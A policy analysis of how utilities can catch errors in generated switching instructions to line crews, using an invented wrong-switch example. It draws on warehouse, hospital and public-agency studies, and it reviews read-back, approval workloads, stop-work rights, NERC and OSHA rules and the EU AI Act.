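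Workers who got their lists from the machine considered the process fairer by about one standard deviation and collected products 15.56% to 17.86% more efficiently. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that only 50 workers took part, though they completed nearly 4,500 lists. The warehouse paid them by the hour, so they had no direct financial reason to speed up. A second experiment with other warehouse workers had similar results.

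The experiment measured productivity and perceived fairness. It could reveal little about compliance, because everyone had to work through the list they received, and it didn't test whether anyone would notice a wrong list. It does show how an employer could misjudge a new system. If crews worked faster after a utility introduced generated instructions, managers might conclude that the instructions were clearer or more accurate, when only their apparent source had changed. Software that a crew rightly considers fair in assigning night jobs could also give them the wrong switch number.

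The effect may not hold everywhere. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) calls the experimental evidence on AI management contradictory. In some studies AI management reduced motivation, while in others it raised productivity, particularly among people who expected a human manager to be biased.

### Cases assigned without a manager

In Bai's experiment, the algorithm and the person handed out equivalent work. An experiment in Peru instead tested the effect of replacing a manager's choices with an algorithm's. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied 95 legal analysts at the national environmental enforcement agency, who handled 1,405 cases against companies. The analysts were office workers, and the software was a conventional optimiser.

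The agency had a backlog and wanted to complete as many cases as possible by the end of 2023. The optimiser picked cases for 56 randomly chosen analysts, using each case's complexity and deadline, the expected working time and the analysts' capacity. Managers picked cases for the other 39. The agency later moved only about 6% of cases to a different analyst, so it mostly used the lists as assigned.

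Analysts given cases chosen by managers completed 44.1% of them on time, while those given the algorithm's lists completed 37.8%. After adjusting for differences between the analysts and cases, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm reduced timely completion by 5 percentage points. The standard error is 2.6 points, so the 95% range runs from a loss of about 10 points to no effect. If the algorithm had made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The managers had fewer analysts to assign during the experiment than usual, so they may have chosen more carefully.

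The likely explanation is that managers knew their staff. When managers assigned the work, an experienced analyst's case was 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than a less experienced analyst's. Under the algorithm, the difference was 3 points. The optimiser had no data on analysts' writing ability, knowledge of the mining sector or reliability under pressure. It built some of the lists before the agency had hired the people who would receive them. The loss in timely completion came mainly from complex cases, although the difference between complex and simple cases was only marginally significant.

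The agency also tested a milder kind of automation by showing suggested completion dates for some cases. This raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points. Among analysts whose managers had chosen the cases, the benefit was 5.3 points, and among the others it was 0.5. Ferreira and Cermeño León conclude that automation works better when it supports human judgement than when it replaces it. That is plausible, but the gap between 5.3 and 0.5 points is small enough to be due to chance. Some analysts may also have finished dated cases sooner by putting off undated ones.

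The main result measures productivity. The researchers found no clear effect on fines or appeals, but these are a rough guide to correctness because they depend on a case getting far enough to produce a decision. The study did not directly measure whether analysts questioned their lists. It is useful here as an example of people mostly using an automated plan as issued and apparently getting less done.

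A utility could lose similar knowledge if software assigned crews to faults. A dispatcher may know that one crew rebuilt the line at S-14 last year and that another has never worked on that type of switch. LARA, the storm-repair system described earlier, has no way to include such facts. The assigned crew can still refuse the job or ask for help, but it may not know that a better-suited crew was available.

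### How targets shape the record

In all these studies, a computer recorded what workers did. That record can be misleading when workers have reasons to meet the computer's requirements. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes many examples from Amazon's warehouses. For this two-year ethnography, the researchers observed three online communities of workers and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in the United States. They did not observe work inside the warehouses, and people who post about their job may have more complaints than most workers. The study is therefore good evidence of how certain practices work, but it can't show how common they are.

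Amazon measures each worker's "rate", the number of tasks completed per hour. Workers reported that a new picker had to collect about 200 items an hour, rising to 420 in the busiest season. Handheld scanners record each item and the time since the last one. A gap of a few minutes can count as "time off task", which the worker has to explain to a manager. One worker believed that more than two hours of time off task led to immediate dismissal.

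Workers responded with what they call tricks. A picker is supposed to walk to each shelf, scan its barcode and then scan the item. One worker printed the barcodes and scanned them all in one place, which raised her rate. Another, who had ten copies of a book to put away, scanned one copy and the shelf ten times, then shelved the whole pile at once. In both cases, the computer recorded correctly completed steps that never took place in that order.

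The same could happen with the S-14 job. Suppose the crew's app requires a tap to confirm that S-15 is open, and the utility ranks crews by how fast they finish. A worker in a hurry could tap the button from the truck. The log would show a confirmation at 04:52, and an investigator might take this as proof that somebody looked at the blades. Recording the phone's location would help, but it could be faked. One Amazon worker said colleagues had used false GPS positions to clock in.

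Apparent resistance can be misleading too. When the software gave them a route with items too far apart, some workers logged out of their scanners, waited five minutes and logged in again for a better one. They refused the instruction in order to meet the company's target. Cheon and Erickson draw on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who saw factory workers turn output targets into a game that gave them a sense of control and also served the company's goals. On this view, a trick can be both resistance and consent, and counting broken rules won't separate the two.

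Some entries that look like idleness are caused by faults in the system. Workers said that scanners logged them out without warning and that a stopped conveyor belt lowered their rate. A manager decided whether to accept the explanation, and some workers thought it helped to be on good terms with the manager.

A worker who stops to ask whether an instruction is right produces the same gap between scans as one who is resting. If that gap counts against the worker unless a manager excuses it, the worker takes a risk by asking but not by keeping quiet. Crews under similar monitoring might call the dispatcher less often about a doubtful switch number, and their silence would look like agreement.

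### A doubt that a bar code settled

A hospital error shows how a worker can doubt an instruction, check it and end up trusting it more. In 2013, a San Francisco hospital run by UCSF gave a 16-year-old patient 39 antibiotic tablets at once instead of the correct one, Robert Wachter, a physician there, told the university (UCSF, 2015). Wachter later interviewed the nurse and centered a book on digital medicine on the case. The hospital was using conventional software rather than a language model.

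A badly designed template in the prescription system contributed to the initial error, an order for 38½ tablets. Rough Type, the blog of the technology writer Nicholas Carr, quotes Wachter's account of what followed. The order went to a $7 million packaging robot, which put the tablets into sealed packets with bar codes. A pharmacist used to check the robot's work, but the hospital had dropped this step because it considered the robot so accurate.

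According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), the nurse thought the dose looked large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead, she scanned the bar code on the first packet, and the system confirmed that the dose was 39 tablets. She wondered whether the patient was in a research programme, and gave him all 39. MDedge, a news site for doctors, reports that staff discovered the error only when he complained of anxiety, confusion and numbness. He had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived.

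The bar-code check worked as designed. It compared the packet with the order, and they matched because the robot had filled the packet from that order. The nurse doubted the order itself, which the scan couldn't test. Checking the order would have required a separate source, such as the normal dose for a patient of that weight or a pharmacist's independent review.

A crew at S-41 could make the same mistake. A worker who feels uneasy might scan the plate on the switch and be reassured by a green tick, which would mean only that the plate matches the instruction. An app could reduce this false reassurance by stating what it had and had not compared. The worker would know that the scan had not resolved the doubt if the app showed a message such as "Plate matches instruction. Instruction not compared with current plan."

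Wachter chose this case because it was remarkable, so it doesn't show how often such checks mislead people. He also believes that digital systems make care safer on balance. But the steps that led the nurse from doubt to acceptance were ordinary: the person to ask was busy, the scan took a second, and a possible explanation came to mind. A simple record of scans and doses would show a matching bar code and a completed order, but not her doubt.

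### Why an override rate cannot measure oversight

Counting how often people reject automated instructions may not show whether they are checking them, because people reject instructions for different reasons. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), citing documents seen by Business Insider, reports that managers were overriding or disabling software that moves workers around a warehouse as the number of packages changes. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, managers didn't trust the recommendations, particularly when these might leave their own area short of staff. Many also thought that conditions on the floor changed too much for the software to judge well.

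Many of the overrides were probably bad for the warehouse as a whole if managers were protecting their own figures, but many were probably good if managers were responding to something the software had missed. Amazon was planning stricter enforcement, which would presumably reduce overrides in either case.

The problem can be put in numbers. Let f be the share of instructions that are faulty, c the share of faulty instructions that a crew rejects, and r the share of correct instructions that it rejects. Then

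override rate = f × c + (1 − f) × r

A utility that knows only the override rate has one equation with three unknowns. It can't work out c, the share of faults caught, which is the figure that matters most for safety. In the following invented example, three crews each receive 1,000 instructions and reject 50:

| Crew | Faulty instructions received | Faulty ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Override rate | Faulty ones carried out |
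|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 5 | 5% | 5 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 5% | 45 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 45 | 5% | 0 |

Crew A is very good at telling faulty instructions from correct ones, while crew B is hardly better than chance. Crew C rejects as many correct instructions as crew B but catches every faulty one. Whether its 45 unnecessary objections are a problem depends on how much disruption they cause. If an objection means a phone call about a live line, it may be well worth making.

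A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose crew A's rate falls from 5% to about 1%. The software may have improved, so that only 5 instructions in 1,000 are faulty and the crew still catches nearly all of them. Or the crew may have come to trust the software, as participants in laboratory experiments often do, and now catches 5 of the 50 faults instead of 45. The override rate is about the same in both cases, but the share of all instructions that are faulty and get through is about one in 2,000 in the first case and one in 22 in the second.

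The override rate also depends on how the utility counts. If a crew rejects one step of a six-step job, the rate is 100% if the utility counts jobs and about 17% if it counts steps. A crew can also be right to reject an instruction but wrong about what to do instead, as when it correctly refuses to open S-41 but then wrongly opens S-13 on a guess. The utility therefore needs to record the rejection separately from the action that followed, and to include cases in which a crew quietly did something else and marked the step as done.

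To learn whether crews are catching faults, a utility has to examine the instructions they followed as well as the ones they rejected. For each crew, it could investigate all 50 rejections and a random sample of 100 of the 950 instructions the crew carried out. For crew B, with 45 undetected faults, the sample would contain at least one more than 99% of the time. For crew A, with 5, it would contain none about 57% of the time, so finding none is reassuring but doesn't prove that the crew caught every fault.

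Reviewers would need to check the plan against the rules as well as the text against the plan, because the plan itself may be wrong. For some jobs, they would also need to talk to the crew or visit the site.

Utilities' records of failed jobs, such as the "knockbacks" at SA Power Networks, may already contain some relevant evidence. For each failed job, planners could note whether the crew found a fault in the plan, had trouble carrying out a correct plan, or misunderstood the plan. Extra effort discourages objections, as it did in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, so the crew could give a short spoken reason for the planner to write up. Crews would probably also speak more freely if they knew that a mistaken objection wouldn't count against them.

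## Read-back, approval, stop-work rights and legal duties

Power companies had ways to catch bad instructions long before language models wrote any. A dispatcher approves the order, the crew talks the job through, the worker repeats each command over the radio, and people on site can stop the work. Whether each of these checks can catch a model's mistake depends on what it compares.

### One faulty instruction, from approval to report

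Suppose the model has written S-41 wherever the plan for the S-14 job has S-14. S-14 is on Mill Road, and S-41 is on Quarry Lane, the next road. The utility has a release gate, which withholds an instruction until it has passed its checks and a person has approved it. No software compares the numbers, so only the dispatcher checks them.

The dispatcher is supposed to check the text against the plan and the plan against the rules. But it is four in the morning and the text makes sense, so the dispatcher releases it without opening the plan.

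Before work starts, the crew leader then holds a job briefing on the hazards, the procedure and the precautions. The crew compares the text with its training and its knowledge of the area. Somebody might ask why a job on Mill Road begins on Quarry Lane. If nobody does, the briefing only passes the wrong number on to the rest of the crew.

Some utilities are moving these briefings from paper to software. Occupational Health & Safety's *Electric and Gas Utility Picks Platform to Digitize Crew Safety Briefings* (2026) reports that PPL, a US utility group, has signed a five-year agreement for such a platform. The article gives the companies' expectations but no results, and doesn't mention generated text. If a utility used such a platform with generated instructions, and the software filled in the briefing form from the instruction, both would contain S-41, and the crew might take the match as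 confirmation.

Over the radio, the dispatcher orders the worker to open S-41, the worker repeats the order, and the dispatcher confirms it. At the switch, the worker sees that the number plate matches the written instruction and opens S-41, so Quarry Lane loses power. The worker then tests whether the damaged section is without power, as it should now be. This test should reveal the mistake unless the storm has already cut power to the line.

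Finally, the crew reports that S-41 is open. If the dispatcher compares the report with the text, the two will match. Calls from customers on Quarry Lane may reveal the mistake sooner.

| Stage | Comparison | Does it expose S-41? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Text with plan, and plan with rules | Yes, if the approver opens the plan |
| Job briefing | Text with the crew's training and local knowledge | Only if somebody knows where S-41 is |
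| Read-back | The worker's words with the dispatcher's | No |
| Number plate | Plate with text | No |
| Voltage test | The line with the state it should be in | Yes, unless the line was already dead |
| Report | The crew's account with the text or the plan | Only if the dispatcher uses the plan |

After the text is approved, most of these comparisons use it as the standard, so they can't reveal a mistake in it. A simple improvement would be to show the dispatcher the row from the plan, instead of the generated sentence, during the radio call and the report.

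### What read-back catches

In a read-back, which the power industry also calls three-part communication, the receiver repeats an instruction and the sender confirms or corrects it. Suppose the dispatcher orders "S-fourteen" and a worker beside a running engine hears "S-forty". The worker repeats "S-forty", and the dispatcher corrects it. This takes a few seconds and needs only the radio. But if the dispatcher's screen wrongly shows "S-41", the worker can read back the order correctly and still have the wrong number. The read-back may even make the crew more confident in that number, as the bar code did for the nurse in the hospital case.

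Communication failures seem to cause only a minority of switching errors. NERC's *Project 2007-02, COM-002-4 Operating Personnel Communications Protocols Rationale and Technical Justification*, from the body that writes North America's grid reliability standards, cites two studies from the 1990s or earlier. EPRI reviewed nearly 400 switching mishaps at utilities and attributed about 19% of the errors to communication failures. A study of dispatchers at 18 utilities put the figure at 18%. If those shares still hold, perfect communication would still leave about four-fifths of the errors.

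Neither figure measures how often workers read back an order wrongly or how often the dispatcher misses the error. Nobody appears to have published these rates for switching calls, although utilities that record their calls could calculate them.

Sending generated text straight to a crew's phone would prevent mishearing, but it would also remove the call in which a second person listens. A utility could keep the call and have the worker read out the switch's number and road from the site before operating it, while the dispatcher checks them against the plan's row. The dispatcher could then notice a mismatch such as "S-41, Quarry Lane" against "S-14, Mill Road". The call would take hardly any longer, but the check would work only if the worker read the plate rather than the phone and the dispatcher had the plan open.

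### Software that listens to switching calls

A trial by EPRI, the software company Datch and a large utility is closer to field crews' work than most of the evidence on AI and instructions, because it used real calls between the control room and the field. DISTRIBUTECH's *How a utility can use AI to identify operator-to-field-operator miscommunications*, a conference summary, describes the trial's software, which picks out the switching calls, transcribes them and separates the two speakers. It then extracts names and numbers, and language models look for words or phrases that don't match. The team aims to alert both people during the call but tested the idea on recordings.

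The summary calls the demonstration successful but doesn't give the share of mismatches the software caught or the number of false alarms. The software evidently raised too many alarms, because the team planned to reduce them and rank them by severity. False alarms are hard to prevent in a noisy place. If the software misheard one switch number in a hundred, a shift with 1,200 spoken numbers would produce about 12 false alarms, probably far more than the real mistakes.

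The software compares what the worker says with what the dispatcher says, so, like an ordinary read-back, it misses errors that both people make. If both wrongly name S-41, it detects no mismatch. Giving it the plan as well would fix this, since it could then sound an alarm as soon as the dispatcher named the wrong switch.

EPRI's *Success Stories 2025-2020* (2025) also mentions field tests of voice assistants at three US power companies. The assistants helped create work orders, retrieve data and communicate about safety. EPRI reports less paperwork, more accurate data and better safety in noisy places, but again gives no figures.

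### Digital procedures in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants are a useful comparison because their workers follow written procedures for most tasks. According to *Dynamic Instructions for Nuclear Power Plant Field Workers*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, many US plants replaced paper procedures with electronic copies on handheld devices. The copies look much like the paper versions but let workers record readings and notes. This makes it easier for workers to document something odd, but gives them no new information to check the instructions against.

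*Digital Procedure Systems for Nuclear Reactors* (Ulrich, Folk and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the same laboratory to build digital procedures for DOME, a test site for advanced reactors. Newer systems like these can also track which steps are complete, display live plant readings beside a step, check limits, and select the steps that apply under current conditions. The procedures are for control-room operators, not field workers, and the project doesn't use a language model to write the steps.

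Line crews often lack live readings. If the instruction displayed S-15's actual position next to step 2, a closed switch would be obvious. But many hand-operated switches have no sensor, so the software could display only the last reported position.

Letting software choose the steps is riskier. Operators have less need to interpret conditions, but they may not see the steps the software has ruled out. If the record wrongly showed S-15 as open, the software could leave out the check of S-15. To guard against this, it could show the omitted step in grey with the reason "Not required: S-15 recorded open."

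Approving such a procedure also becomes harder. Its writers have to produce the text and also define how the procedure behaves, including its branches, calculations and user permissions. One lesson from the project was "You almost have to be an operator to build these". Ulrich and colleagues also warn that a change to a shared template can spread to every procedure that uses it. They suggest using the authoring software to track changes and approvals, and producing a fixed document for the records that shows the changes.

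It is too early to know whether the system prevents errors. The laboratory plans a formal simulator study for early in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. In preliminary observations, the system appeared most useful for operators' logging.

### How much time an approver has

The dispatcher who released "Open S-41" without opening the plan may have had little choice. Nobody seems to have measured how long dispatchers take to review generated instructions, so the following figures are assumptions. Comparing the six-step text with the plan takes two minutes, and comparing the plan with the rules, the network diagram and other crews' work takes another three, so a full review takes five minutes.

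Suppose 40 crews are at work in a storm and each needs a new job every two hours, which makes 20 instructions an hour. If changes to the plan mean that half of these need a second version, the total is 30. The time available for each one is

minutes per instruction = 60 × approvers × share of their time free for reviewing ÷ instructions per hour

Dispatchers also talk to crews, watch the network and deal with emergencies, so suppose that half their time is free.

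| Situation | Instructions per hour | Approvers | Minutes available for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 4 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Storm with 40 crews | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Severe storm with 80 crews | 60 | 2 | 1 |

On an ordinary day, the dispatcher has time for a full review. In the storm, the dispatcher has just enough time to compare the text with the plan, so a dangerous plan could get through. In the severe storm, the dispatcher doesn't have time even for that comparison. Full reviews would take five approvers in the storm and ten in the severe storm.

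Averages also hide queues. If instructions arrive at random and review times vary at random, a single approver's queue has an average wait of

average wait = review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of the approver's available time taken up by reviews. With five-minute reviews, the wait is 5 minutes when u is 50%, but 45 minutes when it is 90%. The pressure to hurry therefore becomes severe well before the approver runs out of time.

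Approval is a formality when the approver spent too little time to find an error. The faithful version of the S-14 instruction has about 60 words, which take roughly 15 seconds to read. An approval within 10 seconds of opening the text can't have included a careful reading, let alone a comparison. Managers could find such approvals from the times in the log, but a text may stay open for five minutes only because the dispatcher was on the radio.

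### Reviewing everything, a sample or only flagged instructions

A utility could respond by reviewing fewer instructions. In the earlier illustration, 95 of 1,000 instructions were faulty. The software flagged about 255 instructions, of which about 85 were faulty and 170 were correct. Suppose the approver corrects 90% of the flagged faulty instructions. Without a flag, the approver finds half of the faults of ordinary difficulty, but perhaps only a tenth of those that the software missed.

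| Policy | Reviews | Time at 5 minutes each | Faulty instructions that reach crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all, with flags | 1,000 | 83 hours | 13 to 17 |
| Review a random tenth, without flags | 100 | 8 hours | About 90 |
| Review only flagged ones | 255 | 21 hours | About 18 |

Sampling is a poor way to protect the next crew, because nine out of ten instructions get no review. It is better for measuring quality. When software also flags instructions, reviewing a small sample of the unflagged ones is the only way to learn what it misses, but this is slow. About 10 of the 745 unflagged instructions are faulty, so a manager would have to sample about 190 to have a 95% chance of including a faulty one, and would then still have to recognise the fault.

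Reviewing only the flagged instructions looks best on these figures. Reviewing the other 745 would take 62 more hours and catch between one and five more faults. That may be worth doing if one of those faults could kill somebody, but nobody has 62 spare hours during a storm, and pretending to review everything probably means reviewing the flagged instructions less carefully.

A better rule would be to review every flagged instruction and every instruction that restores power or involves a second supply. The S-14 job would then always get a full review. In the first storm, reviewing the flagged instructions alone would take about 38 of the 60 minutes the two dispatchers have between them each hour. In the severe storm it would take about 77 minutes an hour, so the utility would still need more approvers, fewer false alarms or fewer instructions at a time.

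Utilities should mark unreviewed instructions "checked by software only", because a crew that assumes a dispatcher has checked everything is worse off than one that knows which instructions a dispatcher hasn't checked. Procedures such as Bonneville's require a dispatcher to approve every switching order. A utility with such a rule can vary how closely the dispatcher reviews each order, but it cannot skip the approval.

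Reviewing reusable material is much more efficient. Lecomte and Germain explain that people at the railway company CLEARSY review everything the language model proposes before keeping it. The model writes rules and code that engineers can use on many projects, so each review covers many uses. The nearest equivalent for a utility is to review its sentence templates thoroughly before the storm season.

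### Stopping the job

Stop-work authority is a worker's right to halt a job they believe is unsafe. It usually comes from company policy or a union agreement, and it can be much broader than legal protection. US federal rules protect a worker who refuses a task in good faith if a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury. The worker must also have no reasonable alternative and no time to call in the regulator, and must have asked the employer to correct the danger where possible. In the European Union, the 1989 directive on health and safety at work protects workers who leave a place of "serious, imminent and unavoidable danger".

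A worker who only finds it odd that a job on Mill Road begins on Quarry Lane might not qualify under either law. Company policy should cover such doubts about generated instructions, because the first sign of an error may be just an odd detail.

Nobody appears to have measured how often line crews use stop-work authority when a job is behind schedule, but there are good reasons to suspect that they use it less. If a crew stops for 20 minutes while 200 customers are waiting, the record shows 67 lost customer-hours, even if the stop prevented an accident that would never appear in the record. Beck and colleagues found that people object less when objecting takes effort, and Amazon's warehouse workers had to justify gaps of a few minutes in their work. Line workers do have a much stronger reason to object, because their own lives are at risk.

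The number of times crews stop work would be as ambiguous a measure as the number of overrides. A utility could learn more by tracking how long crews wait for an answer when they call, and whether they call less often as the wait grows.

Utilities can make it easier for crews to object by offering an option short of stopping work. A worker could ask the dispatcher to read out the plan's row for the next step, which takes a minute and lets the worker raise a doubt without accusing anyone of a mistake. The utility could exclude that minute from the crew's performance figures. It would also help if someone other than the original approver answered, because a person who has just released an instruction may defend it.

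### US rules on operating communications

NERC's standard COM-002-4 governs how grid operators give orders. The US energy regulator FERC made it mandatory in its 2015 final rule, *Communications Reliability Standards*. The standard remains in use, and Texas RE, a regional enforcement body, notes in its *2026 CMEP IP Update* that communication protocols and operating instructions are a new oversight priority for 2026.

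NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* (2017) binds organisations, not individual crew members. Transmission operators, balancing authorities and reliability coordinators, which run or oversee the high-voltage grid, must write communication protocols, train their operators and assess at least once a year whether operators follow the protocols. Local distribution companies and generator operators have fewer duties. They must train staff before those staff receive spoken orders, and during emergencies the staff must repeat an order and get confirmation, or ask to hear it again.

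Workers don't have to repeat the instruction word for word. Using their own words lets them show that they have understood it, but switch numbers can't be paraphrased, so a utility would be wise to require exact numbers in its own protocol.

The standard has large gaps for generated instructions. It covers commands about the Bulk Electric System, which broadly means the network at 100,000 volts and above, so it wouldn't apply to the S-14 job, which is on a local line. The mandatory chain of communication also tends to end at the company receiving the order. For example, the communications procedure of ERCOT (2021), the Texas grid operator, covers instructions to transmission operators and scheduling companies.

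The read-back duty also applies only to spoken orders from one person to another. A crew that reads a generated order on a phone has no duty under this standard to repeat it, even on a high-voltage line. If a dispatcher sends one message to many receivers at once, they have to confirm only that at least one received it. NERC's drafting team didn't intend the definition to cover electronic instructions from one system to another. It is unclear whether the definition would cover text that software wrote and sent to a worker without a dispatcher.

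Utilities can go further in their own manuals. SnoPUD's *Communications*, from a public utility in Washington State, requires three-part communication for instructions to change or maintain the state of any part of its electrical system. Such a rule would cover a spoken order to open S-14.

### US rules on job briefings

OSHA's standard for electric power work, 1910.269, applies much more directly to the crew's work. It binds employers, including contractors. State safety agencies apply similar rules to many publicly owned utilities, which federal OSHA doesn't cover directly.

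Before each job, the employer must give the employee in charge the available information about the site's safety-related characteristics and conditions, such as voltages, the condition of poles and the location of circuits. The employee in charge must then brief the crew on hazards, work procedures, special precautions, protective equipment and control of energy sources. One briefing a day is enough for repetitive, similar jobs, but the crew needs another if a significant change during the work could affect safety. A worker alone doesn't need to hold a briefing, but the employer must ensure that the job is planned as if one were required.

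If the utility's records show S-15 and nobody tells the crew about it, the employer may well have broken this rule, however the instruction was written. A revised plan that adds a supply through S-16 also calls for a new briefing. But the employer can meet the duty by talking to the crew. The rule doesn't require the employer to hand over the solver's plan, disclose that a model wrote the text, or give the crew a way to compare the text with the plan.

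### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply, and some AI used to manage workers. The main duties for these two categories do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

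A model that words switching instructions seems to be a safety component under the amended definition, though this is open to argument. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify, so a supplier might describe its product as a writing aid. But the European Union added that this exclusion doesn't apply to a system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An instruction to close S-14 that omits the dispatcher's condition could kill somebody.

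However, a tool that writes work orders doesn't fit the original Act's description of infrastructure safety components well. The Act's explanatory text describes these as systems that directly protect people or equipment but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water pressure monitors. The Act also exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, provided they pose no significant risk of harm. A tool that summarises maintenance records might qualify for this exemption, but it is hard to see how one that writes switching steps could.

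A system that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits is high-risk, and so is one that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. Software that sends crew 1 to fault 2 because that crew is nearest would probably not be high-risk, but it probably would be if it chose the crew because its members usually finish quickly.

Utilities that install a system before December 2027 may avoid the duties for longer. The Act will apply to existing high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after that date. Replacing the language model might count as such a change, but the Regulation doesn't settle this. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

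#### Duties on suppliers and utilities

The Omnibus left the central duties on oversight, instructions for use and logging unchanged. Suppliers of high-risk systems must design them to record events automatically and must provide instructions for use that cover accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

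The utility is the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system under its authority. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out its duties:

- Follow the supplier's instructions for use, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.
- Tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.
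- Suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities if there is reason to think that the system presents a risk.

A dispatcher who has one minute for a five-minute review during a storm arguably lacks the necessary "support", although the Act sets no minimum time. The duty to suspend use also gives crews' reports legal weight. If several crews report wrong switch numbers and the utility files the reports as ordinary failed jobs, it may miss the point at which it has to act. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is longer than the 90 days for which NERC requires companies to keep voice recordings.

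Technical standards would normally turn such general duties into specific tests. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists only one of the requested standards as published, the one on quality management. The others, including any that might define adequate human oversight, were still in development.

Two lighter duties already apply in December 2026, even if a system isn't high-risk. Employers must take measures to support AI literacy among staff who deal with the operation and use of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Suppliers of systems that generate text must mark the output in a machine-readable way, with an exception for tools that don't substantially alter the meaning of their input. A supplier might claim this exception for a model that only puts a plan into words.

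### Does any rule require that the crew can check?

None of these rules requires an employer to give the crew both the instruction and the plan, or the time to compare them. COM-002-4 lets a receiver ask to hear an order again, but the dispatcher can satisfy the request by repeating the same wrong number. OSHA's briefing rule comes closest to a right to check. It gives the crew information about the site and its energy sources, which is often what they need to question an instruction, but it doesn't require anyone to show where the instruction came from.

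The AI Act requires employers to tell workers that they use a high-risk system, but not to explain the basis of each instruction. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but it excludes decisions based on critical-infrastructure systems. A line worker could therefore be entitled to an explanation of why software assigned them the night job, but not of why the instruction was to open S-41. Even where the right exists, a worker would normally use it after the decision, when the switch might already be open.

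The Act leaves utilities free to choose who oversees a system. Most would presumably choose the dispatcher, but a utility could name the crew leader. It would then have to give the crew leader the necessary competence, authority and support, and the supplier would have to ensure that he or she could interpret and override the system's output. That would be hard to achieve for a crew leader at a pole without the plan's rows and a diagram.
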